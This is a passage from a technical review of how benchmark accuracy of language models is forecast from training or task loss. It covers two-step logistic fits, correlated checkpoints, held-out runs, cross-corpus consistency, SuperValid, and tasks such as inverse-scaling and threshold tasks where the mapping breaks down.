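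The first four versions have the same step one, so the differences between them come from step two. Leaving out the first half of each run and adding the artificial point both helped, but together they reduced the average error by only half a point. Magnusson and colleagues say the first change helped because it removed noisy checkpoints with high losses. Because the logistic is symmetric, removing high-loss points may also improve the fit of its upper half. None of the versions led to substantially better choices between corpora than the basic one.

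The last version fails because N and D rise in a fixed ratio in DataDecide, which makes their effects impossible to separate. Many combinations of the five constants fit the small models about equally well but give very different forecasts. Bhagia and colleagues could estimate separate terms for N and D because they trained each model size for four lengths.

These results don't show that intermediate checkpoints improve step two, because every two-step version uses some of them. The single-step versions use only final checkpoints, but they also change the formula, so they can't isolate the effect. A direct test would fit the same curve once to final checkpoints and once to all checkpoints, then compare the forecasts for the same large models.

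*Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* comes closer to a two-step forecast from final scores. Its plots show one final checkpoint per training budget, and its two-step logistic appears to be fitted to the same data. Its mean relative error on larger models was 6.4%, about the same as for DataDecide's basic version, but the benchmarks, models and extrapolation distances all differ. The result shows that a two-step forecast can work reasonably well without intermediate checkpoints if researchers have dozens of finished runs, whereas the ladder study had only 16.

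In DataDecide, Magnusson and colleagues also used intermediate checkpoints in a simpler way, ranking corpora by the scores of models of a single size. The resulting decisions were as good as those from final checkpoints with the same training compute. The models in each comparison had reached the same point in their schedules, so the effect of the learning rate should largely cancel out.

### How many independent points there are

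Neighbouring checkpoints are not independent measurements. In the longest 1.3B run, which lasts about 163,000 steps, they are 1,000 steps apart, so neighbours late in the run share more than 99% of their training. If one checkpoint scores higher than expected from its loss, the next probably will too.

The moving average adds further correlation. Two neighbouring smoothed scores share four of their five original scores, so their errors have a correlation of 0.8 even if the original noise was independent. Fitting programs usually treat errors as independent when they calculate the standard errors of the constants, so the smoothing alone would make those standard errors about √5, or 2.2, times too small.

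A whole run can also lie slightly above or below the curve, for example because of its seed or model size. More checkpoints from that run do not remove such an error. If the errors of any two checkpoints in a run have correlation ρ, and each run supplies n of the m points, the effective number of independent points is roughly

m / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The 16 runs provide 1,400 points, or about 88 per run. If points within a run have a correlation of only 0.1, the effective number of points falls to about 145. At 0.5 it falls to about 32, and at 1 it falls to 16, since each run then counts as a single point. The true correlation probably varies between benchmarks, but unless it is very close to zero, the number of runs matters much more than the number of checkpoints.

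Runs with more checkpoints have more influence on the fit. The 1.3B models supply 36% of the ladder's points, and their longest run supplies more than four times as many as the shortest 190M run. Bhagia and colleagues limited this imbalance by saving longer runs less often. If they had saved every run every 200 steps, the 10x runs would have supplied 56% of the points instead of 29%.

Dividing each squared error by the number of checkpoints in its run would give all runs equal weight. Equal weighting is not always better, because the larger models are closer to the target and may deserve more influence. But the person fitting the curve should choose the weights deliberately, rather than let them depend on how often checkpoints were saved.

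### Holding out whole runs

Testing a fit on randomly chosen held-out checkpoints overstates how well it forecasts. Each held-out checkpoint has neighbours in the fitting data that are almost the same model, and after smoothing they share some scores. The test therefore measures how well the curve fills gaps within a run, not how well it predicts a model that nobody has trained yet.

*Abra* (2026), a paper on image-generating models, holds out checkpoints and models separately. It holds out single checkpoints from the middle of a run to check how well it interpolates a loss curve, and leaves out each whole model in turn to see whether any one has too much influence on its scaling law. The law stayed nearly the same except when the model with 60 million parameters was left out.

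For the ladder study, the closest internal test would be to fit the curve without the four 1.3B runs and then predict them. This would still be easier than the real forecast. On HellaSwag, the test would extend the curve from the lowest remaining loss, about 0.76, to 0.73, while the forecast for the 7B target extends it from 0.73 to 0.65, about three times as far. Passing the test therefore would not guarantee a good forecast, though failing it would be a clear warning.

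Holding out models can also show which step causes an error. *Hinted Scaling Laws* reports a two-step fit to one run at each of ten compute budgets, with the larger models held out. The S-curve fitted well, but with enough models held out, the predicted loss became inaccurate and so did the final forecast. More checkpoints for step two would not have fixed this, because the error came from step one. The largest model, trained with 10^23 operations, lay close to the steepest part of the curve, where small errors in loss change the predicted accuracy most.

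Choshen and colleagues found that cross-validation, which holds out parts of the data in turn, did not identify models with unusually good or bad seeds. They name the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model as one that made predictions worse. They advise training at least five models of different sizes, each with a different seed, instead of training the same size several times.

A close fit is also weak evidence that a forecast is accurate. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) points out that scaling laws with nearly equal fitting errors can extrapolate very differently, and recommends examining the predictions of all such fits. Step two has the same problem when the data cover only the lower part of the S-curve.

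### A procedure for the fit

1. Train several sizes of model on the data mixture planned for the target, and complete the learning-rate schedule in every run. With a limited budget, put more of it into larger models than into longer runs, because Bhagia and colleagues found that size did more to reduce the forecast error.
2. Save a similar number of checkpoints in each run. Measure task loss and accuracy on all of them with the same prompts and scoring method.
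3. Drop the first 10% of each run and smooth loss and accuracy over five checkpoints, without mixing runs. Repeat the fit with only the later half of each run.
4. Set the floor to the accuracy of very small models, or estimate it if many checkpoints lie on the flat part of the curve. If the loss is task loss, add the point at zero loss and 100% accuracy.
5. Fit the curve by least squares from several starting values, both with and without equal weights for the runs. Check whether the final checkpoints lie consistently above or below it.
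6. Leave out each run in turn, then all runs of the largest size, and record the errors on the models left out.
7. Fit step one separately, using one loss per run averaged over its last few checkpoints.
8. Put the predicted loss into every curve that fitted about equally well, including those from steps 3, 5 and 6, and report the range of accuracies along with the main forecast.

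## Whether one curve fits different models and data

The logistic curve gives a single accuracy for each loss. To use it on a new model, a developer has to assume that models with equal loss have equal accuracy, apart from noise, whatever their size, training length, data or architecture:

expected Acc, given L and everything else about the model = f(L)

If one curve fits different models and data, loss is a sufficient statistic for accuracy, meaning that once we know a model's loss, no other fact about the model improves the prediction.

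Few forecasts need one curve to fit all models and data. Bhagia and colleagues needed a shared curve only for models of different sizes and training lengths, while the Llama 3 team needed one that fit two generations of models.

### How models with equal loss can differ

Validation loss is an average over many kinds of text. Suppose half of a validation set is science articles and half is fiction. One model has a loss of 0.80 bits per byte on the science and 1.00 on the fiction, and another has the reverse. Both have a validation loss of 0.90, but the model that predicts the science articles better will probably score higher on ARC-Easy.

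Task loss avoids this problem because it comes from the benchmark's own answers, but it is still an average over questions. In the invented example below, the closest wrong answer has a loss of 0.90 on every question.

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Question 4 | Task loss | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 100% |
| Model B | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 0.80 | 50% |

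Task loss therefore determines accuracy only if, as the average loss falls, the spread of losses across questions and the losses on the wrong answers change in the same way in every model. Different training data or a different architecture could easily change either one. A new tokenizer also changes the unit of per-token loss, but measuring loss in bits per byte largely removes this problem.

Where the curve is steep, even a small sideways shift changes the forecast noticeably. If a new corpus moved the HellaSwag curve sideways by 0.02 bits per byte, a forecast near the midpoint would be wrong by about 4.6 percentage points.

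### Models trained on one corpus

The ladder models support the assumption in its narrowest form. Their checkpoints fall on one curve per benchmark. Given the true task loss of the two larger target models, these curves also predicted their accuracy with an average relative error of 3.7% for the 7B model and 3.5% for the 13B model. If the curve shifted steadily with model size, we would expect a larger error for the 13B model, which has about ten times as many parameters as the largest ladder model.

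This agreement holds only in the ranked-answer format. In the lettered format, Bhagia and colleagues found that the 7B and 13B models lay on different curves, which they had to fit separately.

Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026) ran a broader test in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, a study of what to do when fresh training text runs out. They trained models with 14 million to 600 million parameters on samples of Dolma-3, a public corpus. Some runs used each document once, some repeated the same documents, sometimes for 64 passes, and some added paraphrases. A small language model wrote these by turning documents into questions, mathematics problems, FAQs or tables.

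Qin and colleagues plotted average accuracy on five benchmarks against validation loss in bits per byte, and the repeated and paraphrased runs fell on a single curve. They also fell on a single curve when each benchmark was plotted separately. Qin and colleagues concluded that validation loss is a sufficient statistic for downstream capability "regardless of training settings". Training on repeated or paraphrased text could plausibly have broken the link between loss and accuracy. For example, repetition might have taught a model to memorise, and paraphrases might have improved its answers to questions more than its predictions of ordinary documents.

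That conclusion goes beyond what the experiment tested. All the training text came from Dolma-3 or paraphrases of it, the validation text came from the same corpus, and every model had the same architecture. The evidence is also visual, with no measurement of how far the points scatter around the curve. On some benchmarks, small models are a weak test because models near the accuracy floor score alike whether or not they share a curve. Even the 1.3B ladder model averages only about 38% on OpenBookQA.

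The PIQA results of Chen and colleagues, where a lower validation loss often came with a lower score, are weak evidence against the conclusion.

### Models trained on different corpora

In *Loss-to-Loss Prediction*, Brandfonbrener, Anand and colleagues (2024) trained 88 models on each of six corpora: four largely of web and educational text (FineWeb, FineWeb-Edu, SlimPajama and SmolLM Corpus), one of mathematics (ProofPile 2) and one of code (StarCoder). The curve relating training loss to benchmark error was different for each corpus.

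Part of this difference arises because training loss is measured on each model's own corpus, and some corpora are easier to predict than others. Under the fitted scaling laws, the lowest reachable loss is 0.85 per token for StarCoder and 2.17 for FineWeb. A loss of 2.2 would therefore mean an almost perfect model of FineWeb but a poor model of StarCoder.

*LLMs on the Line* removes this difficulty by measuring every model on the same validation texts. It uses more than 6,000 checkpoints. It changes one factor at a time and retrains from scratch to test whether the new models lie on the old curve from validation loss to task loss. Changing the corpus moved the curve substantially. Even removing duplicate documents from The Pile, a large mixed corpus, moved it slightly.

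The table shows four of the models, each with about 420 million parameters and trained on about 8 billion tokens. All losses are per token, and the last four columns are task losses.

| Training data | Architecture | Validation loss on FineWeb-Edu | HellaSwag | PIQA | ARC-Easy | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Pile (uncopyrighted part) | Mamba | 3.32 | 3.23 | 4.14 | 6.07 | 4.51 |
| C4 | Mamba | 3.31 | 2.94 | 3.73 | 6.34 | 5.04 |
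| FineWeb-Edu | Mamba | 2.90 | 3.01 | 3.94 | 5.27 | 2.14 |
| FineWeb-Edu | Llama | 2.90 | 3.02 | 3.96 | 5.73 | 2.24 |

The Mamba models trained on The Pile and C4 have almost the same validation loss. The C4 model predicts answers to the everyday questions in HellaSwag and PIQA better, but does worse on the school and academic questions in ARC-Easy and MMLU. No single correction to validation loss could account for both differences. The C4 model also has a lower HellaSwag loss than the models trained on FineWeb-Edu, although its validation loss is 0.41 higher.

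Task loss predicts accuracy much more consistently across corpora than validation loss does. When Brandfonbrener and colleagues compared the loss on correct answers with benchmark error, models from all six corpora fell roughly on one trend for each benchmark. They suggest that training data affects accuracy only through this loss. If so, a forecast based on task loss only needs a stable relationship between task loss and accuracy. A forecast based on validation loss also needs a stable relationship between validation loss and task loss, which changes with the corpus.

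They add that the trend may not hold strictly at high losses, for example on SciQ and HellaSwag, and they had difficulty finding a formula that fitted it. In *DataDecide*, accuracy became a better guide to the best corpus than the probability of the correct answer, which also suggests that some differences between corpora remain. Results that look like one trend on a plot can still be a few percentage points apart, and the corpora that developers compare often differ by no more than that.

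The relationship between the two losses also affects the shape of the accuracy curve. Brandfonbrener and colleagues describe it with a shifted power law:

task loss ≈ K × (training loss − E₀)^κ + E₁

E₀ is the lowest reachable training loss, E₁ is the task loss at that point, and K and κ are fitted constants. For models trained on FineWeb-Edu, κ is 1.08 for HellaSwag, so task loss falls almost in proportion to training loss. For ARC-Easy, κ is 0.36. Lowering the training loss from 3.0 to 2.5 reduces the task loss by about 1.0, and lowering it by another 0.3 reduces the task loss by nearly as much again. If accuracy is a logistic function of task loss, it therefore can't also be an exact logistic function of validation loss on a benchmark like ARC-Easy.

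### Architecture, size and training method

*LLMs on the Line* finds that architecture has only a limited effect on the curve from validation loss to task loss when the corpus is the same. This holds even between Llama models, which are transformers and can look back at every earlier token in their context, and Mamba, a state-space model that carries a fixed-size summary of the earlier text. Model size, context length and learning rate have almost no effect.

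The two FineWeb-Edu models in the table have equal validation losses, and their HellaSwag and PIQA losses differ by at most 0.02, but the Llama model's ARC-Easy loss is 0.46 higher. A slightly smaller pair trained on FineWeb-Edu has a gap of 0.36 in the same direction, so the difference is probably not just noise. When the training data is The Pile, however, the larger Llama model's ARC-Easy loss is 0.11 lower than its counterpart's. Architecture may therefore matter little on average but still shift the forecast for a single benchmark.

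Changing the tokenizer also made little difference when loss was measured in bits per byte. However, one group of downloaded models lay clearly off the curve. These models used weight tying, in which the same parameters represent tokens at the input and the output. *LLMs on the Line* suggests this as a possible cause but doesn't test it.

These comparisons measure only task loss, so they can't show whether accuracy also agrees. For example, Mamba models trained on FineWeb-Edu never rose above chance on ARC-Challenge, although their task loss followed the expected curve. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, a single curve from validation loss to accuracy did not fit models of different sizes. Size might affect how well a model ranks the answers at a given task loss, so this finding doesn't contradict the loss results.

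Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, tested the assumption under unusually controlled conditions. They generated training text from known rules or from an existing language model, so they could calculate the lowest possible loss exactly. They then trained models until they were close to that limit and found three ways to change downstream performance while the loss stayed almost the same:

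- Continuing to train after the loss had stopped falling improved accuracy.
- Larger models did better than smaller ones.
- Models trained with an extra objective designed to harm downstream performance did worse than normally trained models.

Downstream performance correlated with flatness, a measure of how little the loss changes when the parameters change slightly. Liu and colleagues proved that standard training tends towards flatter solutions, which could explain why extra training helps when it no longer reduces the loss.

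Their result matters less for ranked-answer scoring than the paper's title suggests. Most of the models learned to fill in masked words, and the tests either trained the models further or trained a small classifier on their internal representations. Two models can assign identical probabilities to every text but represent it differently. Ranked-answer scoring uses only the probabilities, so it would give those two models the same score.

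However, real models do not reach the lowest possible loss, and benchmark questions are not a random sample of their training text, so two models with the same validation loss can assign different probabilities to the answers. Liu and colleagues cite earlier work by Xie and colleagues in which larger models learned better from examples in the prompt than smaller models with similar perplexity. That finding is more directly relevant to OLMES, whose prompts contain such examples.

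The training procedure may also matter. *LLMs on the Line* cites a 2024 study by Saunshi and colleagues in which models that gained layers during training had a markedly different relationship between perplexity and accuracy. A developer who starts adding layers during training should check that the old curve still fits before using it.

### Three candidate losses compared

Bhagia and colleagues ran their full two-step forecast with each of three intermediate losses. The table gives the absolute errors for the 7B target in percentage points, with the largest benchmarks at the top.

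| Benchmark | Task loss | Validation loss on C4 | Task cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.6 | 1.1 | 9.0 |
| HellaSwag | 1.2 | 3.7 | 5.9 |
| ARC-Easy | 8.0 | 1.0 | 4.5 |
| Social IQa | 1.2 | 3.7 | 0.5 |
| PIQA | 0.8 | 0.6 | 2.5 |
| CommonsenseQA | 3.1 | 4.2 | 1.9 |
| ARC-Challenge | 10.4 | 0.9 | 13.1 |
| OpenBookQA | 5.2 | 1.0 | 3.5 |
| Average of all eight | 3.8 | 2.0 | 5.1 |

The published average errors are 3.6 points for task loss, 2.2 for C4 loss and 5.3 for task cross-entropy. These averages match the individual errors only without OpenBookQA. C4 loss has the lowest average error with or without OpenBookQA, although the caption to these figures describes its errors as higher overall. C4 loss also has the lowest average error for the 13B target, at 3.5 points over all eight benchmarks, compared with 4.2 for task loss and 5.3 for task cross-entropy.

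The advantage of C4 loss comes almost entirely from the two ARC benchmarks. Without them, the average error for the 7B model is 2.0 points with task loss and 2.4 with C4 loss, and for the 13B model it is 2.0 and 3.9. The large ARC errors with task loss come partly from step one, which overestimated the 7B model's loss by 7% on ARC-Challenge and 13% on ARC-Easy.

Task cross-entropy does worst on average, largely because its narrow range magnifies errors from the first step. On ARC-Challenge, a 4.7% error in the 13B model's predicted task cross-entropy led to a 19.5% relative error in its predicted accuracy.

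Bhagia and colleagues still recommend task loss as the general choice. They give most weight to the two largest benchmarks, MMLU and HellaSwag, where task loss gives the lowest error for both targets. Weighted by number of questions, the 7B error averages 1.9 points with task loss and 2.1 with C4 loss. They are also cautious about the low C4 error on OpenBookQA, because that benchmark has only 500 questions and the curve fitted even the ladder models poorly there.

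Their other reason is that C4 may resemble these benchmarks. Loss on a general web corpus could be much worse at predicting accuracy on a test of medicine or law, while task loss is always measured on the test itself. The comparison also favours C4 loss because every model was trained on the same data mixture. Developers who compare different mixtures face the corpus shifts described above, which affect validation loss much more than task loss.

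### SuperValid

Another option is to keep validation loss but choose the validation text more carefully. Sun and colleagues designed SuperValid to produce text that covers a capability, such as general knowledge or reasoning, without copying the format of any one benchmark. It has four stages:

1. A language model reads the benchmark questions in one domain and extracts up to six key concepts from each.
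2. A search tool looks for passages about each concept in FineWeb.
3. Another language model discards passages that are not closely related to the concept.
4. A language model rewrites and expands the remaining passages into study material, with explanations, related facts and new questions with worked answers.

For example, one source question is about which condition an obese person with a breathing-related sleep disorder most likely has. The extracted concepts include obstructive sleep apnoea, and the finished text contains an explanation of its mechanism, symptoms and frequency, followed by new questions about them. The full set contains 86,102 such texts in six domains, based on 16 benchmarks.

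Sun and colleagues fitted one curve per domain to 14 open models from several developers, including Qwen, DeepSeek and Kimi models. They also tested simpler validation texts in the knowledge domain. The last column shows their mean squared errors converted into typical errors in percentage points.

| Validation text | Mean squared error | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Full SuperValid text | 0.00067 | 2.6 |
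| Retrieved passages without rewriting | 0.00231 | 4.8 |
| Benchmark questions with the correct answers filled in | 0.00729 | 8.5 |

The poor result for filled-in benchmark questions may not count against task loss, because the two measurements probably differ. Task loss covers only the answer, while these samples also include the question, and a model's loss on the question's wording is a weak indicator of whether it knows the answer. Some of the open models may also have seen the benchmark questions during training, which would lower their loss by different amounts.

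A more direct test of the shared curve used a single model trained on 2 trillion tokens. Halfway through training, Sun and colleagues increased the share of synthetic text in the data. Ordinary validation loss jumped relative to capability at the switch, so the checkpoints before and after it needed different curves. With SuperValid loss, all the checkpoints stayed close to one curve. Across three models that differed in architecture and data, SuperValid loss again tracked performance better than ordinary validation loss, even after the tokens in the ordinary loss were reweighted using a published method.

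SuperValid loss also fell regularly with compute in a series of models with 10 million to 324 million active parameters, so it could serve as the target of step one. The open models are a less certain test. Each model's loss is measured per token with its own tokenizer, so part of the difference in loss between families may come from different units. A Qwen model also wrote the validation text, and its style may be easier to predict for the eight of the 14 models that are Qwen models.

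The validation text also depends on the benchmarks, because its concepts come from their questions. If a benchmark covers a subject badly, the text is likely to have the same gap. A stronger test would build the text from one set of benchmarks and predict scores on others in the same domain. It would use models from families left out of the fit and measure loss in bits per byte.

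## Tasks on which the mapping fails

A logistic curve can describe only accuracy that rises once from a floor and then levels off as loss falls. Some tasks follow a different pattern, and on others the small models show too little of the rise to determine where the curve lies. The table groups these failures by the assumption they break.

| What happens as loss falls | Assumption it breaks | Example |
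|---|---|---|
| Accuracy stays at chance, jumps, then climbs slowly | There is one symmetric rise, and the small models show its beginning | MMLU in the lettered format |
| Accuracy falls, or falls and then recovers | A lower loss never means a lower accuracy | questions containing "not" |
| Accuracy varies with no visible trend | The rise is larger than the noise | BoolQ |
| Models with equal loss get different scores | All models lie on one curve | HellaSwag, with loss measured on program code |

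### A delay followed by a jump

The ladder models score near chance in the lettered format, so Bhagia and colleagues studied that format with checkpoints of their 7B and 13B target models. Accuracy stayed at chance early in training, rose rapidly, and then grew slowly and steadily. The rapid rise came at about 70,000 steps for the 7B model and 20,000 for the 13B model, and within each model it came at the same time on every benchmark.

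No logistic curve fits the relationship between task loss and accuracy for these checkpoints. A curve steep enough to follow the jump in accuracy levels off right after it, but the measured accuracy keeps climbing.

The shared timing suggests an explanation: the skill of connecting an answer to a letter is the same on every benchmark. Suppose a model can make this connection on a share s of four-option questions and guesses on the rest. Then

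lettered accuracy ≈ 25% + s × (accuracy its knowledge would allow − 25%)

The published MMLU equations give a rough idea of the size of the jump. At the steps where the jumps occurred, they put both models at a task loss of about 0.83 bits per byte, which corresponds to an accuracy of about 46% in the ranked-answer format. If s went from 0 to 1 around that point, lettered accuracy would climb from 25% to about 46% while the loss hardly changed. After that, only better knowledge could raise it. The best ladder run ends at a loss of about 0.94, before the jump. (The true losses at the jumps were probably somewhat higher than 0.83, because the equations describe finished runs and the learning rate was still high.)

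Bhagia and colleagues then fitted a separate logistic for each model to only the third phase, using steps 170,000 to 450,000 of the 7B run and 50,000 to 150,000 of the 13B run. Given the true task loss, the curves predicted final MMLU accuracy with relative errors of 3.0% for the 7B model and 1.0% for the 13B. The two-step forecasts were off by only 0.3 and 0.4 points, respectively. For the 7B model, the two steps' errors must have partly cancelled, since 3.0% of any score above chance (25%) is at least 0.75 points.

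These forecasts are accurate, but they require about half of the 7B training run and a quarter of the 13B run, or roughly 15 and 19 times the compute of the whole ladder. A developer can therefore use them only after starting a run, to help decide whether to finish it.

### Loss thresholds

*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, from a team at Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University, reports a similar delay on several tasks. The team trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese text, and tested checkpoints on 12 datasets. On eight of these, including HellaSwag and WinoGrande, performance improved from the start. On the other four, it stayed at the level of guessing until pretraining loss fell to about 2.2. These four were MMLU, the Chinese exam benchmark C-Eval, the math word problem set GSM8K, and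 a Chinese translation of GSM8K.

The team describes such tasks with a piecewise function. If P is performance rescaled so that guessing scores 0, and η is the threshold, then

P(L) = f(L) if L < η, and 0 otherwise

where f rises as loss falls. Results from models above the threshold show only that η must be lower than their losses. They contain no information about f. The team also trained 28 smaller models, with 300 million to 6 billion parameters and 33 to 500 billion tokens each, and all of them scored close to chance on the four delayed tasks. A developer with only those 28 runs could not have forecast when MMLU would start to rise, or how fast.

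Switching to a continuous score did not remove the threshold. On MMLU and C-Eval, the probability of the correct option began to rise at about the same loss as accuracy did. The Brier score, for which lower is better, fell earlier, but it did not fall below 0.75, the score of a model that gives each of four options 25%, until the models crossed the threshold.

The team attributes the delay to difficulty, because the reading test RACE has a similar exam format to MMLU and accuracy on it improved from the start. GSM8K supports this view because it requires written answers, so choosing between letters can't explain its delay. Format probably still matters for MMLU, since ranked-answer accuracy in the ladder study rises gradually above chance while accuracy on the lettered version jumps. The loss value of 2.2 applies only to this team's tokenizer and mixture of text.

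Scores at the floor can also hide progress that another test would reveal. *Hinted Scaling Laws* adds varying amounts of help to each question and finds that accuracy rises smoothly with the amount of help, even for models that score near zero without it.

### Falling and U-shaped scores

On some tasks, better text prediction leads to worse answers. TruthfulQA, for example, asks about popular misconceptions. Misconceptions are common in ordinary text, so a model that predicts such text better may also be more likely to choose them.

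The Inverse Scaling Prize, a public contest, collected eleven tasks on which larger models did worse. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) retested them on Google's PaLM models, the largest of which had 540 billion parameters and used about five times the training compute of any model in the contest. As the models grew, scores fell and then recovered on six tasks, rose throughout on one, and kept falling on the other four.

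The paper suggests that the six tasks contain a distractor task, an easier task that models learn first and that leads to wrong answers. One prize task, NeQA, adds a negation to questions from OpenBookQA. A weak model guesses, a better one answers the question as if the negation were absent, and a stronger one takes the negation into account. If the model falls for the distractor on a share d of four-option questions, answers a share n correctly and guesses on the rest, then

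Acc = n + 0.25 × (1 − d − n)

Accuracy is 25% when d and n are both 0, drops to 10% when d reaches 0.6, and climbs to 72.5% when d falls to 0.2 and n rises to 0.7. A logistic curve fitted to the first two stages would not predict this recovery. It would predict a further fall or, if the fit requires accuracy to rise as loss falls, be almost flat.

*Inverse Scaling* (2023), the report on the contest, also describes the opposite reversal. On a task that tests whether models resist instructions hidden in the input, scores first improved with model size and then declined. A curve that fit the small models well would have mispredicted the larger ones. *Emergent inabilities?* (2023) tracked the contest's ten multiple-choice tasks and TruthfulQA during pretraining, and warns that performance on an established benchmark may also start to fall as models grow.

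A flat average can hide movements in both directions. Wu and Lo (2025), in *U-Shaped and Inverted-U Scaling Behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, tested 56 models on MMLU and divided its questions into ten groups by difficulty. They scored each question as

−(p − 1)²

where p is the correct option's share of the probability given to all the options. A perfect answer scores 0, and an even split between four options scores −0.5625. The difficulty of a question is its average score among models too small to have left the floor.

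Scores on the hardest questions fell with compute and then rose, while scores on the easiest rose, fell and then rose again. The two patterns roughly cancelled out until scores on the easiest questions began their second rise, which was about when overall accuracy began to rise sharply. Wu and Lo found similar opposing trends on five other multiple-choice tasks.

One of the hardest questions asks where heat "doesn't flow from" according to the second law of thermodynamics. Models trained with fewer than about 3 × 10^22 operations gave an average probability of 18% to the correct option, "cold to hot without external energy", and 29% to "hot to cold without external energy", which would be right without the negation. But they also gave 29% to "cold to hot ever", so overlooking the negation is at most part of the explanation.

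Sorting the questions by difficulty may have produced some of the opposing trends. Suppose small models perform no better than chance but put more probability on one option as they grow. Their scores would then rise on questions where that option happens to be right and fall where it is wrong. Because Wu and Lo used the same small models to measure difficulty, they would have put the questions with rising scores in the easy groups and those with falling scores in the hard ones. This would not explain why scores on the easy questions fell again. Their plots also use compute instead of loss, so they do not directly show a U-shaped loss-to-accuracy curve.

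Wu and Lo used this pattern to forecast accuracy. Using only models below the take-off point, they fitted one polynomial to the easy third of the questions and another to the hard third, then averaged the two and converted the result to accuracy. On MMLU, the method predicted the rise in accuracy beyond that point, while a sigmoid fitted to overall accuracy did not. The test is not fully independent, because they chose the polynomials to suit the shapes they had already seen and they identified the take-off point by hand from the full data.

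### BoolQ and the missing trend

A task can show no trend simply because the models tested have losses that are too similar. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) found no trend between C4 loss and BoolQ accuracy across 200 DataDecide checkpoints with 20 million to 1 billion parameters. BoolQ accuracy did show a trend in the models of Gadre and colleagues, which cover a wider range of losses.

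The effect of a narrow range is easy to quantify. For a straight line through n independent points, the standard error of the slope is about

σ / (s √n)

where σ is the noise in accuracy and s is the standard deviation of the losses. Halving the spread of the losses doubles the error, and it takes four times as many independent points to compensate. BoolQ had the noisiest accuracy of the ten benchmarks in the ladder study, so it needs an especially wide range.

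Even an accurate forecast on such a task is weak evidence that the curve works, because an error in the predicted loss can offset an error in the curve. This happened on two tasks in the ladder study. On BoolQ, the predicted task loss for the 7B model was off by 11.4%. The predicted accuracy was off by 4.3% when the curve was given the true loss, but by only 1.8% when it was given the predicted loss. On WinoGrande, the accuracy error was 23.7% with the true loss and 8.9% with the predicted loss.

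### How common irregular tasks are

Lourie and colleagues also estimated how often these problems occur. They took the published results of Gadre and colleagues on 46 tasks, including HellaSwag, BoolQ and many from the large collection BIG-bench, and plotted performance against validation loss. They counted a task as predictable if some simple transformation made the relationship close to a straight line:

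f(performance) = a × g(loss) + b

The exponential curve of Gadre and colleagues has this form. By this standard, 18 of the 46 tasks, or 39%, were predictable. Lourie and colleagues sorted the other 28 into five groups:

- inverse: performance falls as loss falls
- nonmonotonic: it changes direction
- noisy: it improves, but with a lot of scatter
- trendless: it shows no clear direction
- breakthrough: it stays flat and then rises sharply, so a sigmoid describes it better

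The choice of validation text can change which models seem better. When Lourie and colleagues measured loss on C4, models trained on C4 and on RedPajama (another large public corpus) lay on the same HellaSwag curve. When they measured it on code in 100 programming languages, the C4 models scored much higher than RedPajama models with the same loss. RedPajama contains a lot of code and C4 very little, so a C4 model that predicts code as well as a RedPajama model probably predicts ordinary English much better. On CoQA, a test of conversational question answering, RedPajama models looked better when loss was measured on C4, but C4 models looked better when it was measured on code.

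Some irregular curves may come from the test setup rather than from the way models learn the task. Lourie and colleagues compared trends on the ten tasks that appear in both the Gadre study and DataDecide, using models trained on the same corpora. CommonsenseQA changed direction in the Gadre results but rose cleanly in DataDecide. MMLU rose in both, but with a different shape and a different amount of noise. The two studies used different evaluation programs, and Lourie and colleagues list differences in the prompts, the number of solved examples, the answer format and, for CommonsenseQA, the number of options. They left Social IQa out of their analysis because one version of the program used by the Gadre study had incorrect answers in its key.

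### Replies to the 39% figure

The 39% figure excludes breakthrough tasks, which a logistic, being a sigmoid, may fit well once the data include the rise. Lourie and colleagues count these tasks as irregular because a sigmoid is hard to extrapolate from its flat part. They classified the shape of the observed points and did not forecast the performance of held-out models. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) therefore overstates the result when it says that only a minority of these scaling laws extrapolate reliably.

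Many of the Gadre study's models were also small, so a task that looks trendless there may still rise in larger models. The Apple team disputes the claim that forecasts are generally unreliable in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, using 130 runs of up to 17 billion parameters. At a fixed ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, the team's direct forecasts for runs with up to 6.7 times more compute missed by an average of 2.0 points over twelve benchmarks. But these are popular benchmarks on which models were already known to improve, and the team excluded runs within five points of chance from the fit. The results show that forecasts can work on well-behaved tasks, but they don't establish how common such tasks are.

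Gadre and colleagues forecast only the average over 17 of their 46 tasks, and never claimed that every task was predictable on its own. Averaging 17 tasks reduces independent noise by a factor of about four and blends jumps at different losses into a gradual rise. However, the average can rise smoothly while an individual task gets worse.

Poor tuning of small models may be another cause. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted scaling laws for loss to models with 4 to 34 million parameters. They found no reliable law when they tried only 4 or 16 combinations of training settings at each scale, but the law was accurate with 256. They argue that forecasts of benchmark scores have the same problem. Poor tuning would mainly affect step one, because if accuracy depends only on loss, a badly tuned model has higher loss and lower accuracy but stays on the same curve.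 Tuning alone is therefore unlikely to explain tasks on which accuracy falls as loss falls.

### A learned predictor compared with the logistic

Hu and colleagues compared the logistic with NeuNeu, a small neural network that learns from past training runs how accuracy develops. They fitted both to the same 144 DataDecide runs, which covered six model sizes and 24 corpora. For the logistic, they fitted a separate curve to each task and estimated its floor from the data.

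The two methods then predicted accuracy over the last 80% of each new run, using different inputs. The logistic used the true average validation loss at every future checkpoint, so all its error came from step two. NeuNeu used the accuracies measured during the first 20% of the run, the amount of compute between measurements, and the probabilities that the model gave to 256,000 individual tokens of validation text, but no future losses.

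Over 66 tasks, the logistic curve had a mean absolute error of 3.56 points and NeuNeu had 1.99. The table gives errors in points for some of the tasks. The "constant" column is for a baseline that always predicts the task's average accuracy in the training data, and "accuracies only" is a version of NeuNeu without the token probabilities.

| Benchmark | Constant | Logistic | Accuracies only | NeuNeu |
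|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 6.6 | 4.0 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| ARC-Easy | 7.9 | 5.0 | 2.2 | 1.9 |
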